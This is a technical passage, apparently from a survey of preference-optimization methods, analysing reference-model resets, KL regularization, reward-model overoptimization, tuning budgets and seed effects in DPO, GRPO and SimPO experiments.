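An iterative run is therefore less regularized than its stated β suggests. Three rounds of DPO at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.033, but a table of hyperparameters would list 0.1 for the three-round run. The logged KL can be just as misleading, because it usually measures the distance from the current reference. In the last row, that distance is almost zero even though the policy has moved as far from the starting model as it can.

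For GRPO the rule is only approximate, because the original algorithm doesn't converge to the exponential form. With two answers and very large groups, one round at β = 1 raises the better answer's probability to 0.67, and a second round raises it to 0.93. A single run at β = 0.5 would reach 0.87, and matching 0.93 would take a β of about 0.35. Resets therefore weaken the KL constraint in the original GRPO more than the rule predicts. The rule works well if GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, since two rounds at β = 1 then reach 0.67, compared with 0.65 for one run at β = 0.5.

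The rule also assumes that each round runs to its optimum. Suppose instead that the program replaces the reference before every update. GRPO's penalty then has no gradient, because the policy and the reference are identical when the program computes it. In DPO, the margin h is always zero, so every pair has weight β/2 and β only changes the size of the step. With either method, only the learning rate, the length of the run and the data then limit how far the policy moves. This isn't necessarily harmful. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO's answers collapsed in length when the reference was not kept in sync with the policy.

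### Can a lower β do the same job?

Developers could lower β instead of resetting the reference model if resets did nothing more than loosen the constraint. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether the two are interchangeable on summaries of Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the human labellers. Ackermann and colleagues trained a second reward model on its preferences, optimized the policy against that second model, and had the gold model judge the results. This setup shows when a policy has learned to score well with the second reward model without writing better summaries.

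They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and makes one update per batch, so the β/k rule should hold fairly well. Runs with resets replaced the reference every 200 updates. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary:

| Model | Before training | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
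|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model added about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but nothing for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Pythia 1B unexpectedly beat Pythia 2.8B when both used resets, which suggests that chance or tuning moves these scores by at least a couple of points. The 16-point gains are much too large to be explained by such variation.

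Unequal values of β are also unlikely to explain the advantage of resets. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried six values between 0.03 and 0.08 with a fixed reference and five between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets. None of the fixed-reference runs matched the runs with resets. They also compared a run at β = 0.06 without resets to one at β = 0.3 with resets, whose equivalent β was 0.05 after 1,200 updates, or six rounds. The reward model used in training scored the two policies about the same, as the rule predicts, but the gold model scored the one with resets much higher.

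A stricter test kept the starting model as the reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in round i. If every round reaches its optimum, this schedule and the resets lead to the same sequence of policies. On Pythia 1B, the schedule clearly improved on a fixed β but didn't match the resets.

This result is more surprising than it looks, because the schedule matches more than the endpoints. If round i − 1 ended exactly at its optimum, then log π_{i−1} equals log π_0 + (i − 1)r/β, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the response. Substituting this into the objective for round i gives

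E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_{i−1}) = i · ( E[r] − (β/i) · KL(π ‖ π_0) ) + constant

The left side is the objective with a reset, and the large bracket on the right is the scheduled objective. Their gradients point in the same direction at every policy and differ only by the factor i, which the Adam optimizer in these runs would largely cancel. So the advantage of resets has to come from what this calculation leaves out, most obviously rounds that don't end at their optimum. The form of the penalty may also contribute, since these runs used k3 in the loss, and its gradient differs from that of the KL divergence in the equation.

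Ackermann and colleagues' explanation fits this. They tracked a Pythia 1B run and found that after each reset the gradients grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradients shrank, and so did the reward model's errors on the policy's own summaries. They argue that continued training moves the policy away from narrow peaks of the reward, which are often mistakes by the reward model, into flatter regions where its scores are more reliable. A reset then anchors the policy to the region it has reached. Under the schedule, the penalty keeps pulling the policy toward the starting model and does nothing specific to keep it in that region.

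The supporting theory assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which is very different from a language model choosing tokens. But the explanation can be tested: if the useful part of a round comes after the reward has stopped rising, longer rounds should help, and they did on Pythia 1B. Ackermann and colleagues settled on 200 updates per round because 400 took too much compute.

Their second set of experiments was less favorable. They trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano supplying the preference labels and judging the answers:

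| Regularization | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole pipeline two more times for the 1.5B model, with a new reward model each time. Across the three pipelines, resets changed the win rate by −2.8, −0.5 and +3.9 points. The gain came in the pipeline with the most accurate reward model. These runs were shorter, at 500 to 1,000 updates, and stopped early when the training win rate peaked. At 200 updates per round, 500 updates leave room for only two resets. This was therefore a weak test of a method that depends on long rounds, though it does show that resets are not an easy way to improve short runs.

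TR-DPO scored between 1.4 points below and 1.8 points above ordinary DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets don't help DPO because it has no separate reward model with peaks to exploit. The offline data may also matter. A reset returns every pair to h = 0 with its full initial weight, so TR-DPO pushes the policy further on pairs it has already learned, without any information about the responses the policy now writes. Gorbatovski and colleagues had a different aim, to counter DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses in a pair. That problem hardly arises when GRPO trains on its own samples, so countering it can't explain why resets helped GRPO.

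### Resets in long GRPO runs

Developers of reasoning models have reset the reference model to continue training after progress stalls. In *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA report, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO for about 16,000 GPU hours. The tasks included mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check. They used DAPO's asymmetric clipping and dynamic sampling but kept a KL penalty, with β = 0.0001.

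Training had eight stages. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team often performed a "hard reset", which replaced the reference model and cleared the optimizer's state (the running averages of past gradients that AdamW uses to set its steps).

The first reset offers the clearest evidence of a reset's effect. When the first stage was extended without one, scores on programming contest problems dropped sharply. After a hard reset with otherwise unchanged settings, validation scores kept rising. Later stages also added new data, a penalty for answers that failed to end properly, more responses per prompt and a longer length limit. The final gains over the starting model, including 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in programming, therefore can't be attributed to the resets alone.

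Liu, Diao and colleagues attribute the stalls to the KL term, which they say increasingly dominates the loss and shrinks the policy's updates. This is hard to reconcile with such a small β. The penalty's downward pull on a token never exceeds β, here 0.0001, while advantages are often near 1. Its upward pull can reach 1, but only on a token that is about 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference.

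Such tokens occasionally appear in long runs, and the team sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common. A separate experiment in *Scaling Up RL* found that even this tiny penalty slowed the loss of variety in the model's answers. This is plausible if the penalty acts mainly on tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing. The penalty may also occasionally produce very large gradients, and a reset would remove their source.

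But clearing the optimizer could have restored stability by itself. The team had no run that reset only the reference or only the optimizer, so we can't tell which mattered. The β/k rule doesn't help explain the recovery either. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.0001 already puts nearly all its probability on the best answers, so dividing β by eight barely changes it. If the new reference helped, it did so by changing the path of training.

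### How a policy can lose its best answer

Huang and colleagues offer a theory of why the path matters. They measure a model's *coverage* by how many samples it takes on average to get one of the best possible responses to a prompt. If a model writes such a response 20% of the time, the average is five samples. This number must stay small for reinforcement learning to work, because training can't reinforce a response that the policy never samples.

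One would expect training on reward to improve coverage, but it can do the opposite. Take three possible responses and a policy that stores a separate score for each, converting these scores to probabilities with a softmax. A step of gradient ascent changes each response's score in proportion to its current probability times its advantage over the average reward. The table shows the result of one step with a learning rate of 1 and no penalty, next to one exact round at β = 1:

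| Response | Reward | At the start | After one gradient step | After one exact round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 10% | 9.7% | 12.4% |
| Decent | 0.9 | 70% | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 16.2% | 9.1% |

The gradient step raises the average reward from 0.73 to 0.76 but makes the best response less likely. The decent response is so common that it gains more probability than the bad one loses, and the difference comes out of the best response's probability. An exact round can't make the best response less likely, because it multiplies that response's probability by the largest factor.

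In this example the loss is small, and the best response would soon recover. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can be severe. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples on average to find the best response. They then train the model with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from which PPO and GRPO descend. Before the policy gets within ε of the maximum reward, the best response becomes exponentially rare in 1/√ε, and training takes exponentially many steps to recover it. They call this coverage collapse. It happens even with exact gradients, so larger groups of samples wouldn't prevent it.

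A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't either, at any β. To get within ε of the maximum, β has to be about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak raises the best response's probability again only after the response has become extremely rare. Resetting the reference model avoids this trade-off. Each round can use a large β, which keeps the policy close to a model that still produces the best response, and the gains add up over the rounds.

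The β/k rule also bounds how many rounds are needed. After k exact rounds, the policy maximizes E[r] − (β/k) · KL(π ‖ π_0), so it scores at least as high on this objective as a policy that keeps only the starting model's best responses, in their original proportions. If the starting model writes a best response with probability p, that second policy has the maximum reward and a KL of log(1/p). The trained policy's average reward is therefore within (β/k) · log(1/p) of the maximum. With p = 0.2 and β = 1, the gap is at most 0.05 after 33 rounds. This is a conservative bound, since five rounds are enough in the two-answer example.

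The theory is furthest from practice in assuming that each training round ends very close to its optimum. Under that assumption, Huang and colleagues prove that the policy keeps at least half of the starting model's chance of a best response on most prompts. For ten rounds and a starting model that needs five samples to produce a best response, the proof requires each round to end within a KL of about 0.00001 nats of its optimum, and no one trains a language model that precisely. This precision is a sufficient condition, so resets may well help without it. The full guarantees also cover only policies that adjust weights on top of frozen features. In the experiment that illustrates the theory, a small simulated problem with exact gradients, resetting the reference every 100 steps led to much faster convergence than keeping it fixed.

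They add that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to the same collapse because it has the same optimum. This is less certain, because the proof covers gradient ascent on the KL-regularized reward, and two losses with the same optimum can reach it by different paths.

The theory is consistent with Ackermann and colleagues' view that rounds should be long. After a reset, the first gradient step is the same as in the table, because the penalty has no gradient until the policy moves away from its reference. The probability of the best response recovers only later in the round, as the penalty takes effect. If the next reset comes before it recovers, the new reference starts with the lower probability.

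### When a reset preserves a mistake

Through the same mechanism, a reset can preserve errors from the training signal. The penalty then pulls the policy toward a model that has already learned from the faulty labels, whereas a fixed reference was never trained on them.

If the reference is reset after each round and the reward changes between rounds, the final policy depends on the sum of the rewards, r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k. Suppose the labels in the two-answer example are reversed in the first round and correct in the second, with β = 1. The first round lowers the probability of the better answer from 0.20 to 0.08. With a reset, the second round only brings it back to 0.20. If the reference stays fixed, the second round's optimum depends only on the correct labels, and the probability reaches 0.40. When both rounds have correct labels, resetting gives the higher probability, 0.65 compared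 with 0.40 for the fixed reference.

Fu and Xue argue that such errors accumulate in iterative DPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds at β = 0.1 on dialogues about helpfulness. After each round, the policy generated new responses, a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked them, and they swapped the labels of a random 10% of pairs. Standard iterative DPO improved through the second round and got worse in the third.

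The decline may have come from the third round taking the policy too far, since its equivalent β was 0.033, rather than from inherited noise. Random swaps that differ in each round partly cancel out in the sum of rewards, while the consistent part of the signal keeps growing. Errors that a judge repeats in every round do accumulate, but they would do the same in a single round at β/k. Running all three rounds at β = 0.3 would be an easy way to check whether the policy moved too far, because the final optimum would then match that of one round at 0.1.

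To remedy this, they build each new reference as a weighted average of the parameters of all policies so far, with weights learned from the preference data. An extra term keeps the weights from concentrating on one model. Without it, the weights tended to settle on a single checkpoint, and the final policy's answers beat those of the model before DPO in 63.0% of comparisons. With the best setting, the final policy's answers won 68.4%, and on prompts from a different dataset the win rate rose from 57.1% to 58.7%.

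This comparison keeps β, the number of rounds and the share of swapped labels the same, so it is fairly good evidence that the choice of reference between rounds matters. It doesn't show that noise is the reason, because an average that includes earlier policies is also closer to the starting model, which strengthens the regularization that repeated resets had weakened.

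## Can unequal tuning decide which method wins?

Unequal tuning can decide which method wins, even when every run is sound. Someone has to choose β, the KL penalty and the schedule of reference resets, and a method that is tried at more settings is more likely to be run at a good one.

### How the ranking depends on the budget

Suppose method A scores 60 at one in ten of its possible settings and 50 at the rest, while method B scores 56 at every setting. A researcher tries n random settings for each method and reports the best result. The chance that all n attempts miss A's good setting is 0.9ⁿ, so A's expected best score is 50 + 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ):

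| Settings tried | A, expected best | B, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 56 |
| 3 | 52.7 | 56 |
| 8 | 55.7 | 56 |
| 9 | 56.1 | 56 |
| 20 | 58.8 | 56 |

B leads when both methods get the same number of tuning attempts, up to eight, and A leads from nine. Each ranking is correct for its budget. Unequal budgets can produce a gap even when the method is the same, since A scores 6.1 points more on average with 20 attempts than with three.

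The table averages over many imagined studies, so a single study can turn out differently. With eight attempts, the researcher finds A's good setting 57% of the time, so A wins more than half the time even though its expected score is slightly lower. Two teams with the same budget can easily report opposite winners.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, turned this idea into a way of reporting results. A team that has already tried many random settings can estimate how good its best score would have been with fewer. If P(V ≤ v) is the share of runs that scored v or less, then

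E[best of n] = Σ_v v · [ P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ]

The bracket is the probability that the best of n attempts scores exactly v. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected score up to about ten attempts, and a neural network did after that. In another experiment, the best of three ways to represent words depended on whether the computing budget was two hours, one day or ten days.

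The formula needs care when there are few runs. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, show that it is biased toward low values and gives poor confidence intervals, and they propose an unbiased alternative. In the example above, a team that ran method A ten times and applied the formula at n = 10 would get 54.9 on average instead of the true value of 56.5, which would wrongly put A behind B.

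More attempts also raise the reported score when the settings make no difference. If scores vary only through random noise, the best of 12 runs is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the true score, and the best of 48 is 2.2 above it. Testing the chosen model on new data removes this inflation but not the real advantage of having found a better setting.

### What happens when researchers tune every method

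The best evidence on tuning comes from comparisons among offline methods, whose runs take little enough compute to repeat many times. SimPO, a loss that uses no reference model, is a useful case because its ranking against DPO keeps changing.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, warned that earlier papers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. They tried four learning rates for every method. For DPO they also tried three values of β, giving 12 combinations. For SimPO, which has a second setting called the target margin γ, they tried two values of β and six of γ, giving 48. SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 6.4 points with a base version of Mistral-7B (21.5 versus 15.1) and by 5.3 points with an instruction-tuned version.

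The larger number of attempts explains little of this lead. With a standard error of about 1.3 points, noise alone would put the best of 48 runs about 0.8 points above the best of 12. The range of β values may matter more. Meng and colleagues tried no β below 0.01 for DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained on the same two public datasets and found that DPO's best β was 0.005 for Mistral 7B and 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B.

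Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight offline losses. For most of them, they tried at least six values of β with three or four learning rates, and the whole study took about 651 GPU-days. Tuning changed some results greatly. For example, ASFT has no β in its original form, and adding and tuning one raised its win rate on Reddit summaries by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. Without this change, ASFT would have looked far worse than most of the other losses, which scored between 90% and 93%.

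The training pipeline can also change which method scores higher. ORPO's original recipe combines SFT and preference training in one stage. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4 for DPO after a separate SFT stage. When ORPO's preference loss was also applied after a separate SFT stage, it scored 24.1.

After tuning, the eight losses were much closer together. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a test of 500 mostly technical requests with a language model as judge, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

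| Loss | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

The first four losses are pairwise and depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The last four are pointwise and push each response's score up or down separately. In the Llama and 14B columns, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so the pairwise losses would take the top four places by chance about once in 70 times (p = 0.014). Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged the three best settings of each loss on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same split,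 so it doesn't depend on one lucky run.

No pairwise loss is consistently best. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, where each score is uncertain by almost 2 points, but trails it by 1.3 points on mathematics at both sizes.

The search was still unequal, but that doesn't explain these results. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO was tried with seven settings and DPO with 18, yet SimPO scored higher. On the Qwen models, SimPO was tried with many more settings than DPO and scored lower. The count of seven also understates SimPO's tuning, because its learning rate and its ratio of γ to β weren't tuned again. The ratio came from Meng and colleagues' recommendations, so SimPO benefited from part of their search.

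The grid also seems too narrow for SimPO. Its best β on both Qwen models was 20, the largest value tested, so a larger β might have improved its results.

### How fast a method gets worse away from its best setting

Many people will never run a large grid, so they need to know how well a method works at ordinary settings. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues studied this in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), using Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium and data about safety and helpfulness. They compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by response length, and judged the answers with a separate reward model.

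SimPO, LN-DPO and DPO were nearly tied at their best settings. SimPO's answers beat DPO's in 51.1% of comparisons and lost in 47.5%. But when Ahrabian and colleagues compared models at the 75th percentile of each method's runs, DPO's performance had fallen much further than that of the other two, and many DPO runs hardly improved on the SFT model. SimPO or LN-DPO would therefore have been the safer choice for someone who could only try a few settings.

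The grids may explain part of this difference. DPO's β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ranged only from 1 to 2.5 and LN-DPO's from 1 to 3.5. At 120 tokens, about the average length of the best DPO model's responses, an LN-DPO β between 1 and 3.5 corresponds to a DPO β between 0.008 and 0.03. Only one of DPO's five values, 0.01, lies in that range. A grid that covers more bad values makes any method look less robust, so a fair test of robustness needs comparable ranges as well as equal numbers of settings.

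Ahrabian and colleagues extended their search ranges until results leveled off or became very erratic, which is a reasonable way to choose them. But the search took roughly 86,000 GPU hours, so few teams could repeat it.

Some studies cover more algorithms. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), compares 17 in about 3,500 runs. This is an average of about 200 runs per algorithm, enough to draw a useful curve of each algorithm's expected best score. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* also benchmarks 16 algorithms with extensive hyperparameter sweeps.

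### One setting for every method: the OXRL study

A study can also give every method the same tuning budget by trying one setting of each. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) did this in about 240 runs with OXRL, a framework that runs 51 training algorithms on shared code. Sharing the code removes a confound, since two implementations of the same loss can give different results.

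The runs trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method. The table gives GSM8K test accuracy for the methods most relevant here. In the table, GRPO refers to the version Li calls SGRPO, which computes its loss token by token.

| Method | Setting | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
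| SFT | | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | no KL penalty | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

The low scores at 3B come mostly from answers in the wrong format. With a looser rule for finding the answer, the untrained 3B model scores 62.9%.

At 1.5B, GRPO leads DPO by 8.9 points, which is the combined effect of several differences between the two runs. GRPO learns from a reward for each of four fresh responses, while DPO learns from a label on a stored pair. Their losses also differ, and GRPO has no KL penalty, whereas DPO is tied to its reference model with β = 0.1. Li ranks design choices by their effect and lists "online vs. offline" at about 9 points and the loss function at about 1, but the 8.9-point gap does not isolate the effect of online training.

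Other rows make it harder to credit fresh data with the whole lead. SFT, which is also offline, trained on correct example solutions and came within 3.6 points of GRPO. GSPO, a version of GRPO that works on whole responses instead of tokens, also used fresh data but reached only 39.6% in a checkpoint taken after one epoch, about 18 points below GRPO. So the choice of loss seems to matter a great deal among online methods, and the 1-point estimate applies at most to variants of DPO. The lead also nearly disappears on MATH, a harder benchmark, where the same GRPO and DPO models scored 26.6% and 26.5%.

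One of Li's DPO variants, described as "Online DPO", scored 48.4%, slightly below ordinary DPO. This would suggest that fresh responses contributed nothing only if the variant generated new responses throughout training. That is doubtful, because the DPO variants took 14 to 27 minutes on one GPU, while GRPO took about 84 minutes on two.

### SimPO's unusual margin

The SimPO runs show how much can depend on a single setting. SimPO's loss on a pair is

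−log σ( βd − γ )

where d is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss aims for a gap of at least γ/β. In the search by Meng and colleagues, this ratio ranged from 0.12 to 0.8 nats per token. In OXRL it was 0.5/0.1, or 5 nats per token.

A gap of 5 nats means that the preferred response's tokens are, on a geometric average, about 148 times as likely as the rejected response's tokens. A log-probability can't be above zero, so the rejected response's tokens would need a probability below 0.7% by the same average, close to what a model that writes fluent mathematics would assign to gibberish.

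The gradient shows what this does to training. Each step pushes d upward with weight β · σ(γ − βd). The table gives this weight as a share of its value at d = 0, for the OXRL settings and for two settings that came out of searches:

| Gap d (nats per token) | Li: β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-Base: β = 2, γ = 1 | Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B: β = 20, γ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
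| 0.5 | 98% | 68% | 100% |
| 1 | 96% | 37% | 2% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 80% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With the two tuned settings, a pair stops contributing once the gap is large enough, whereas with the OXRL settings training keeps pushing the two responses apart at almost constant strength. By contrast, DPO pairs in the same study, at β = 0.1, lose most of their weight by a margin of 29 nats, which is only about 0.2 nats per token for a 150-token solution. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves.

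This may explain why SimPO did so badly at 1.5B and fell below the untrained model at 3B. Correct and incorrect solutions share much of their wording, so training that keeps lowering the probability of incorrect ones can lower the probability of correct ones too. This explanation is an inference from the loss formula, and Li doesn't discuss the ratio or test other values.

The margin may not be the whole explanation. SimPO came first at 7B with the same β and γ. It also trailed DPO by 4.0 points on GSM8K at 7B in the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues. In OXRL it trailed by 10.4 points at 1.5B. The models and data differ, but together the two results suggest that SimPO may have a real disadvantage in mathematics, which the settings could have made larger.

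### Are default settings a fair test?

Li defends using default settings for the DPO variants on the grounds that most practitioners do the same and that a separate search for each of 20 variants would multiply the number of runs. Li argues that tuning might recover some of the differences but would probably not change the main finding that no variant clearly beats ordinary DPO.

The first argument is good for a practitioner who has to pick a method and won't tune it. It is less convincing for SimPO, whose loss averages over tokens and so puts β on a different scale. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 for SimPO, which is 20 to 25 times larger than 0.1, so giving every method β = 0.1 does not treat them equally.

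Limited compute is a weaker reason to skip tuning at this model size. A SimPO run at 1.5B took about 14 minutes on one GPU, so 12 settings would take less than three hours. Trying ten settings for each of the 20 variants, at about 20 minutes a run, would take about 67 GPU-hours, compared with about 235 for the whole study.

The shared learning rate raises the same problem, because using one value for all methods removes a difference between the runs but can still suit one method better than another. In the searches by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best learning rate for DPO was 10⁻⁶ on Llama 3.1 8B but 3 × 10⁻⁷ on Mistral 7B.

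Tuning DPO would probably not close the whole gap to GRPO at 1.5B. The gap is 8.9 points, which is larger than most of the gains from tuning β reported in earlier sections. GRPO was also untuned, so its score could rise as well. The evidence on which β is best is mixed. On mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.1 worked best for Qwen2.5-7B, while *Harnessing Negative Signals* found that 0.001 worked best for a 1.5B model.

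### Seeds and chance winners

Even with fair settings, a ranking can depend on the random seed, which controls things such as the order of the training examples. Li found that OXRL had not been passing the seed to the code that orders the data, so runs that were supposed to differ were identical. A standard deviation of zero meant only that the same run had been repeated.

After fixing this, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO's average fell from 51.2% to 49.1%. SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, and its three new runs scored 36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1%. The original single run had overstated SimPO's accuracy by almost 5 points. The order of the methods stayed the same.

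Li did not repeat the 7B runs after the fix, so SimPO's first place there is based on one run per method. Its lead over DPO is 2.0 points. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1 point from the choice of problems alone, and variation between seeds adds more. The lead also depends on the scoring rule. Under strict scoring, which requires the expected format, SimPO has 85.8% and DPO 83.9%. Under the looser rule, DPO leads with 85.0% to SimPO's 81.0%. The 7B runs may also have differed in other ways, since a SimPO run took about 330 minutes at 7B and 12 at 3B, a larger gap than the difference in model size would suggest.

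Testing many DPO variants also makes false positives more likely. Li trained each of the 20 variants with five seeds and compared 19 of them with ordinary DPO. If no variant truly differed from ordinary DPO and the tests were independent, a threshold of p < 0.05 would still produce at least one false winner or loser 62% of the time. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and gives 0.05/19, or about 0.0026.

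ORPO scored 53.9%, 4.1 points above ordinary DPO (p = 0.013). DPOP, which adds a term to keep the preferred response likely, scored 3.9 points above DPO (p = 0.019). Either result would count as significant in a paper that tested only that variant, but neither passes the corrected threshold. The only variant that passes is SimPO, which scored 11.5 points below DPO.

The correction reduces the risk of declaring false winners, but with so few seeds it also makes real improvements hard to detect. Li states that the design has 80% power to detect differences of 1 point, which is hard to reconcile with a 4.1-point lead that was not statistically significant. By a standard approximation, five seeds per variant give 80% power only for differences of about 3.4 standard deviations, or roughly 7 points here. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses on all five seeds, so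 it is unclear what the variation in their accuracy represents. The results therefore don't rule out that several variants are a few points better than DPO.

Choosing the best of 20 variants is also a kind of tuning. Using ORPO's score would cut GRPO's lead over the offline preference methods from 8.9 to 4.1 points. But if all 20 variants were equally good and each average had a standard error of about 1 point, the highest average would still be expected to exceed their true score by about 1.9 points. Estimating the remaining gap fairly would require new runs of ORPO and a comparable search over GRPO variants.

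Such a search takes much more compute for GRPO. At 1.5B, one GRPO run in OXRL took about 2.8 GPU-hours and one DPO run about 0.33. Testing the same number of settings for each method therefore gives GRPO far more compute, while giving each the same compute lets DPO try about eight times as many settings. Either approach can be reasonable, but they can produce different winners, so a paper that compares the two methods should report both the number of settings and the compute used per run.

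## Does the gain from fresh data survive when regularization is held fixed?

The gain probably survives for instruction following. In the cleanest comparison, DPO gained 12 to 30 points from fresh responses with β and the reference model held fixed. The question is still open for mathematics, because the best-known experiment changed the reference model along with the data.

To isolate the effect of fresh data, two runs must have the same loss, β and reference schedule, and differ only in how old their training responses are. Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments meet this standard on instruction following but not on mathematics.

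### Mathematics and the missing run

The mathematics runs all used the same starting model, learning rate and optimizer settings. Besides the Math500 scores given earlier, the table shows percentage accuracy on 1,980 held-out problems from NuminaMath, which also supplied the training problems, and on AMC23, a set of competition problems.

| Run | Responses regenerated | Reference | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
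|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | never | fixed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 100 updates | updated | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 updates | updated | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | every update | updated | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | every update | fixed | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Every run with fresher data beat offline DPO on all three tests. Regenerating the responses every 100 updates worked about as well as regenerating them at every update, so if freshness explains the gain, occasional regeneration is enough. But the three DPO runs with fresher data also updated their reference model, while offline DPO kept its reference fixed.

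When Lanchantin and colleagues also tried online DPO with a fixed reference, the model's answers became extremely short, and its reward on validation problems was lower than with an updated reference. At the start of training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, so favoring correct answers also favored short ones. They suspect the collapse happened because the model tended to write either very short or very long answers, with few in between. They don't explain why updating the reference prevents it. Faster training also raised the risk of collapse, so a lower learning rate might have prevented it.

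The DPO results on Math500 therefore fill three of four cells:

| | Reference fixed | Reference updated |
|---|---|---|
| Responses generated once | 53.7% | not run |
| Responses regenerated at every update | answers collapsed in length | 58.7% |

The comparison lacks a run that uses offline data with a moving reference. Fresh data would explain online DPO's 5-point gain if that run scored about 54%, while the moving reference would explain it if the run scored about 58%. It would be most useful to reset the reference every 100 updates, because the run would then differ from the semi-online run on the same schedule only in its data.

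### Instruction following with one fixed reference

For instruction following, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses. Every DPO run had β = 0.01 and kept the starting checkpoint as its reference, and the learning rate, gradient clipping and batch size were the same too. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results:

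| Run | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

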